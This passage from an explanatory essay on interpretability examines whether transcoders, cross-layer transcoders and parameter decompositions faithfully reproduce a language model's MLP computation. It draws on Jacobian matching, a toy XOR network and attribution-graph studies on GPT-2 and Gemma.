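As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing how the two networks respond to small changes in their inputs. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of these responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output. In the example above, raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 on the repeated input leaves the three ordinary features inactive. The original's output changes to (1.1, 1, 1) and the transcoder's to (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). For the first three numbers, the original's Jacobian is the identity matrix, and the transcoder's has a one in every position. Treated as long vectors, the two matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.58, although the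 outputs on p are identical.

Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, each Jacobian has about four million entries, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector v during training instead of computing them in full. The penalty is then ‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖², which on average equals the penalty on the full Jacobian difference, up to a constant. In the toy model this removed the datapoint feature, although the features for x₁, x₂ and x₃ remained slightly rotated.

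A transcoder can partly get around the penalty. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to an L1 penalty, but it can still change the Jacobian a lot. The tanh penalty makes this less advantageous. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons, activating it produces one large component in the Jacobian for the concept and nine small ones for the other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched all ten components would also copy side effects of superposition.

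Olah presents these results as preliminary and tests Jacobian matching only on the toy problem. Other researchers have used Jacobians in language models to evaluate trained transcoders rather than to train them. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in Anthropic's 18-layer model and found that the match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. This agrees with the perturbation tests, in which larger dictionaries predicted the MLP's responses slightly less well.

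They propose replacing features with sparsely active linear transforms:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

A transcoder feature always writes the same vector, while transform t in a mixture of linear transforms applies a matrix, UₜVₜ, to the input. At the same L0, these mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. Some of that advantage comes from the design, because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its number of active features, while a single transform had a rank of between 32 and 512 in runs on Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a transform is harder to interpret than the vector a feature writes.

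Addition is part of the motivation for this design. Transcoders represent addition with many narrow features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation can handle many sums. A table of narrow features could give the right answer to every sum and still miss that structure. Olah distinguishes such needless complexity from unfaithfulness, because a description can be accurate without being the simplest available, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

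*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports the most detailed Jacobian results, using transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders' Jacobians had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Almost all of this similarity came from "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. These features alone had a similarity of about 0.3, and the remaining features together had about 0.05.

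The paper also compares pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In transcoders with about a million features, only 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. That is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. Features that are neither stable between runs nor aligned with the MLP's responses look more like products of the transcoder's training than parts of the model.

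That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The test covers only tiny changes to the input, and some of the other features have clear meanings. In a search for features that recognise particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. The paper leaves open whether the original model represents these phrases separately.

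*Sparse Transformer* reports more favourable results for transcoders, which came closer to the known features than sparse autoencoders did across several training methods and levels of sparsity. The paper argues that a transcoder cannot use convenient but unfaithful features, because it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour across the range of inputs. This claim is too strong, given the datapoint feature. Reproducing a computation rules out some unfaithful solutions, but not those that fail only on rare inputs.

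### Skipping an intermediate step

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) can diverge from the original model's mechanism only within a single layer, since it predicts that layer's true output from its true input. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also diverge across layers, because a feature in layer 1 can write to layer 10 without using anything the layers in between computed.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show what can go wrong. They built a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and the network represents true as 1 and false as −1. The first layer has four neurons:

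e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, then e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the reverse holds, f is 1, and if a and b are equal, both are zero. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only when both XORs are true:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, using eight live features in the first layer and none in the second. Four features each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four detected a false XOR and cancelled the intermediate values that did not apply.

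The original network's answer depends on the intermediate values e, f, g and h, but nothing in the CLT reads them, so a graph of the CLT's features would show the inputs producing the answer in one step. A PLT trained on the same network was just as accurate, and its second-layer feature did read the intermediate values.

The CLT's solution adds little to the penalty because it gives extra decoder vectors to first-layer features that have to be active anyway to reconstruct the first layer. The penalty on a feature is tanh(α‖dᵢ‖zᵢ), where zᵢ is its activation and dᵢ concatenates all its decoder vectors. Suppose α is 2, the activation is 1, and the feature writes a vector of length 1 to its own layer. Its penalty is then tanh(2), or 0.964. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to the next layer, the length of dᵢ rises to √2 and the penalty to 0.993. The second decoder vector therefore adds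 0.029, whereas a new second-layer feature with the same activation and a single decoder vector of length 1 would add 0.964, about 33 times as much. With a TopK threshold, which fixes the number of active features, the second decoder vector adds no penalty.

Shallow networks usually need many more units than deep ones to compute the same thing, but the sparsity penalty counts only active features. A table with thousands of entries therefore incurs little penalty if only a few are active on any one input. The size of the dictionary does limit the table. A complete table is easy for 16 inputs, but Lange and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible for most of what a language model does.

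### Evidence from language models

If CLTs take such shortcuts in real models, their early layers should do a disproportionate share of the computation. To test this, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer, of which an average of 12 to 15 were active (the L0). In the CLT, L0 was often more than three times as high in the first layer as in later layers, while in the PLTs it was similar across layers.

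They also compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 2B, using a public CLT and the PLTs from Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release. They added up the positive edges from the features in each layer. Contributions built up steadily with depth in the PLT graphs, while nearly all of them came from the first two layers in the CLT graphs.

Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit a CLT working as intended. If several layers strengthen the same concept, a CLT should represent it with one early feature, and the graph should attribute the whole effect to the early layer. The size of the imbalance also seems to depend on the model or the training. In ByteDance's Cross-Layer TopK transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, described earlier, most of the middle layers had more active features than average.

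The MIT software licence, a memorised text, gives a more direct comparison. It contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Lange and colleagues examined how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The PLT graph had two important groups of late features, one promoting forms of the word "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs in general. On this account, the model uses ordinary grammar to predict a present-tense verb and uses memory only to choose which one.

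The CLT graph also had a feature for saying "sell", but the researchers found no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. The main features connected almost directly to features in the first two layers, which identified individual tokens or were active on nearly everything. This would mean the model simply recalls the licence.

Further tests support the PLTs' account. The present-tense features were active in the expected places on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying them by −0.7 changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, the same intervention shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "printing", which suggests that the features are not just part of one memorised passage.

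Still, no one knows the true circuit for this prediction. The intervention shows that Gemma responds to the direction the features write, but not that it normally computes the verb's tense as a separate step. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right and the PLTs could have added a step. The absence of one feature from one CLT may also just be a gap in its dictionary.

### When several layers act as one

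CLTs are meant to merge layers that strengthen the same information, which is correct if those layers behave like a single larger MLP. Merging shortens the paths in a graph, as on the Copenhagen prompt described earlier, and makes them less fragile. If PLTs miss one feature in a long chain of nearly identical ones, researchers can't trace the path any further.

With the same prompt, it is hard to tell helpful merging from a skipped step. In the PLT graph, Ameisen and colleagues found that Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If this mutual strengthening also happens in the original model, they say, the CLT is unfaithful here.

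Suppose the first layer writes Copenhagen with strength 1. The second layer reads it and writes Denmark with strength 0.5, and the third reads Denmark and adds 0.25 to Copenhagen. One cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature with three decoder vectors can write all of these values. If a researcher suppresses Denmark after the second layer, Copenhagen ends at 1 in the original model but at 1.25 in the CLT. The two models would also differ on a text that mentions Denmark but not Copenhagen, unless the CLT had another feature for that case.

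Lange and colleagues suggest two ways to tell the cases apart. If the second layer writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one it reads, it is probably computing something new rather than amplifying what was there. Researchers can also block the information passing from one layer to the next. The behaviour should survive if the layers contribute to the same feature in parallel, but fail if the later layer needs an intermediate result. Denmark would probably count as a real step by both tests, since it is a different concept from Copenhagen and the third layer depends on it. But its main effect is to strengthen Copenhagen, which looks like amplification.

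*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers preliminary evidence from two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper takes this as a sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a feature that really is spread over neurons in several layers would also not resemble any single neuron, so the correlation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

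### Changing how CLTs are trained

The remedy that Lange and colleagues consider most promising is to penalize features more for writing to many layers. The penalty would use the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of the length of the joined vector. A feature that writes to nine layers with decoder vectors of length 1 would then count as 9 instead of √9 = 3.

One developer who tried this on Qwen3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The change also made the constant inside the tanh harder to set, because decoder lengths varied more. The tanh itself may explain the weak effect. In the earlier calculation, summing the lengths raises the penalty for the second decoder vector only from 0.029 to 0.035, because tanh has almost levelled off. With a separate tanh for each decoder vector, that penalty would be 0.964, the same as for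 a new feature. This would remove the incentive to skip steps, but also the incentive to merge layers that really do act as one.

Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. For an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. The window would prevent long jumps but not short ones, such as the shortcut in the Boolean network, which crosses only one layer boundary.

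Lange and colleagues also mention penalising large differences in L0 between layers, though this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for layers that do little. They also mention rewarding features whose activations follow those of real neurons. They have not systematically tested any of these remedies.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests a related idea, starting each encoder vector of a PLT at the direction of a neuron instead of at random. After training, 92 per cent of features had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11 per cent after a random start. The paper reports that this did little harm to reconstruction. But many features hardly moved from their random starting points in ordinary training, so the high similarity after starting at neurons is partly a result of where the features began.

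### What counts as the same mechanism

Researchers disagree about what a replacement must share with the original to be faithful. One researcher commenting on the Boolean example argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues also require the replacement to take the same intermediate steps as the original.

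A shortcut written by hand, simpler than the one the CLT learned, shows how the two standards differ. It computes the answer with four features that read the inputs directly:

i′ = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

| Test | Original (i) | Shortcut (i′) |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c, d) = (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, −0.9, 0.9, −0.9) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
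| (2, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1), with e set to 0 after the first layer | 0 | 1 |

The two formulas agree whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1, so even testing every fraction in that range would not expose the shortcut. Detecting it by comparing outputs alone requires larger inputs, but changing an intermediate value exposes it even on an input from the training data.

Which standard to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know when a model will fail can ignore a difference in mechanism that never affects a prediction. But that difference matters to someone checking whether the model works through a maths problem or recalls the answer, because they are trying to explain the intermediate steps.

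A third definition requires every intervention on the replacement, such as switching off a feature, to correspond to some change in the original model's weights. Suppose a layer multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5, and a transcoder represents it with a separate feature for each of 100 directions. Switching off one of these features matches no change in the layer's weights, because the layer has only a 2 × 2 matrix, and no change to its four entries would remove the response to one direction while leaving the other 99 as they were. The definition has to refer to weights because researchers can always reproduce the effect of an intervention in the activations by overwriting the layer's output.

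Features that fail this definition might still meet the other two. The 100 features could give good predictions and skip no steps, but they would still divide one simple operation into parts that the original does not have.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the original's weights, which makes the third definition easier to satisfy. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

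W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each part reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c. The parts and a small remainder, Δ, sum to the original weights, so removing a part changes those weights.

A separate network estimates which parts matter for each token. Training then removes random combinations of the other parts, fully or partly, as well as combinations chosen to change the model's predictions as much as possible, and penalises any change that results. Under this definition of faithfulness, any set of parts that includes the important ones should reproduce the output. For example, if two parts cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

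A transcoder feature has no effect while it is inactive. In Bushnaq and colleagues' method, training can leave an unimportant part switched on, and a superfluous part would then distort the output. This should discourage parts invented for a single context. When they increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live features in their PLTs and CLTs grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

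The main test used a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 live parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. The original model's loss was 2.71. Removing unimportant parts at random raised it to 2.84, and scaling every part by its estimated importance raised it to 2.99.

The decomposition did badly on the hardest test, which searches for the most damaging combination of unimportant parts. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160, so many combinations that should have been harmless were not. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable, but they leave open how much robustness a faithful decomposition needs.

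When parameter decomposition was compared with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders (PLTs and CLTs) as a replacement for all four MLPs, it raised the loss less at a given level of sparsity. However, it had been trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's output. When all the methods were trained on matching objectives, parameter decomposition no longer had a consistent advantage, although it did better when the test differed from the training objective.

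*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be recast as a parameter decomposition, in which each feature's encoder and decoder vectors form one part and the feature's activation determines when that part is on. But ordinary transcoder training does not test what happens when inactive features are switched on, and this test is what protects Bushnaq and colleagues' method against invented parts.
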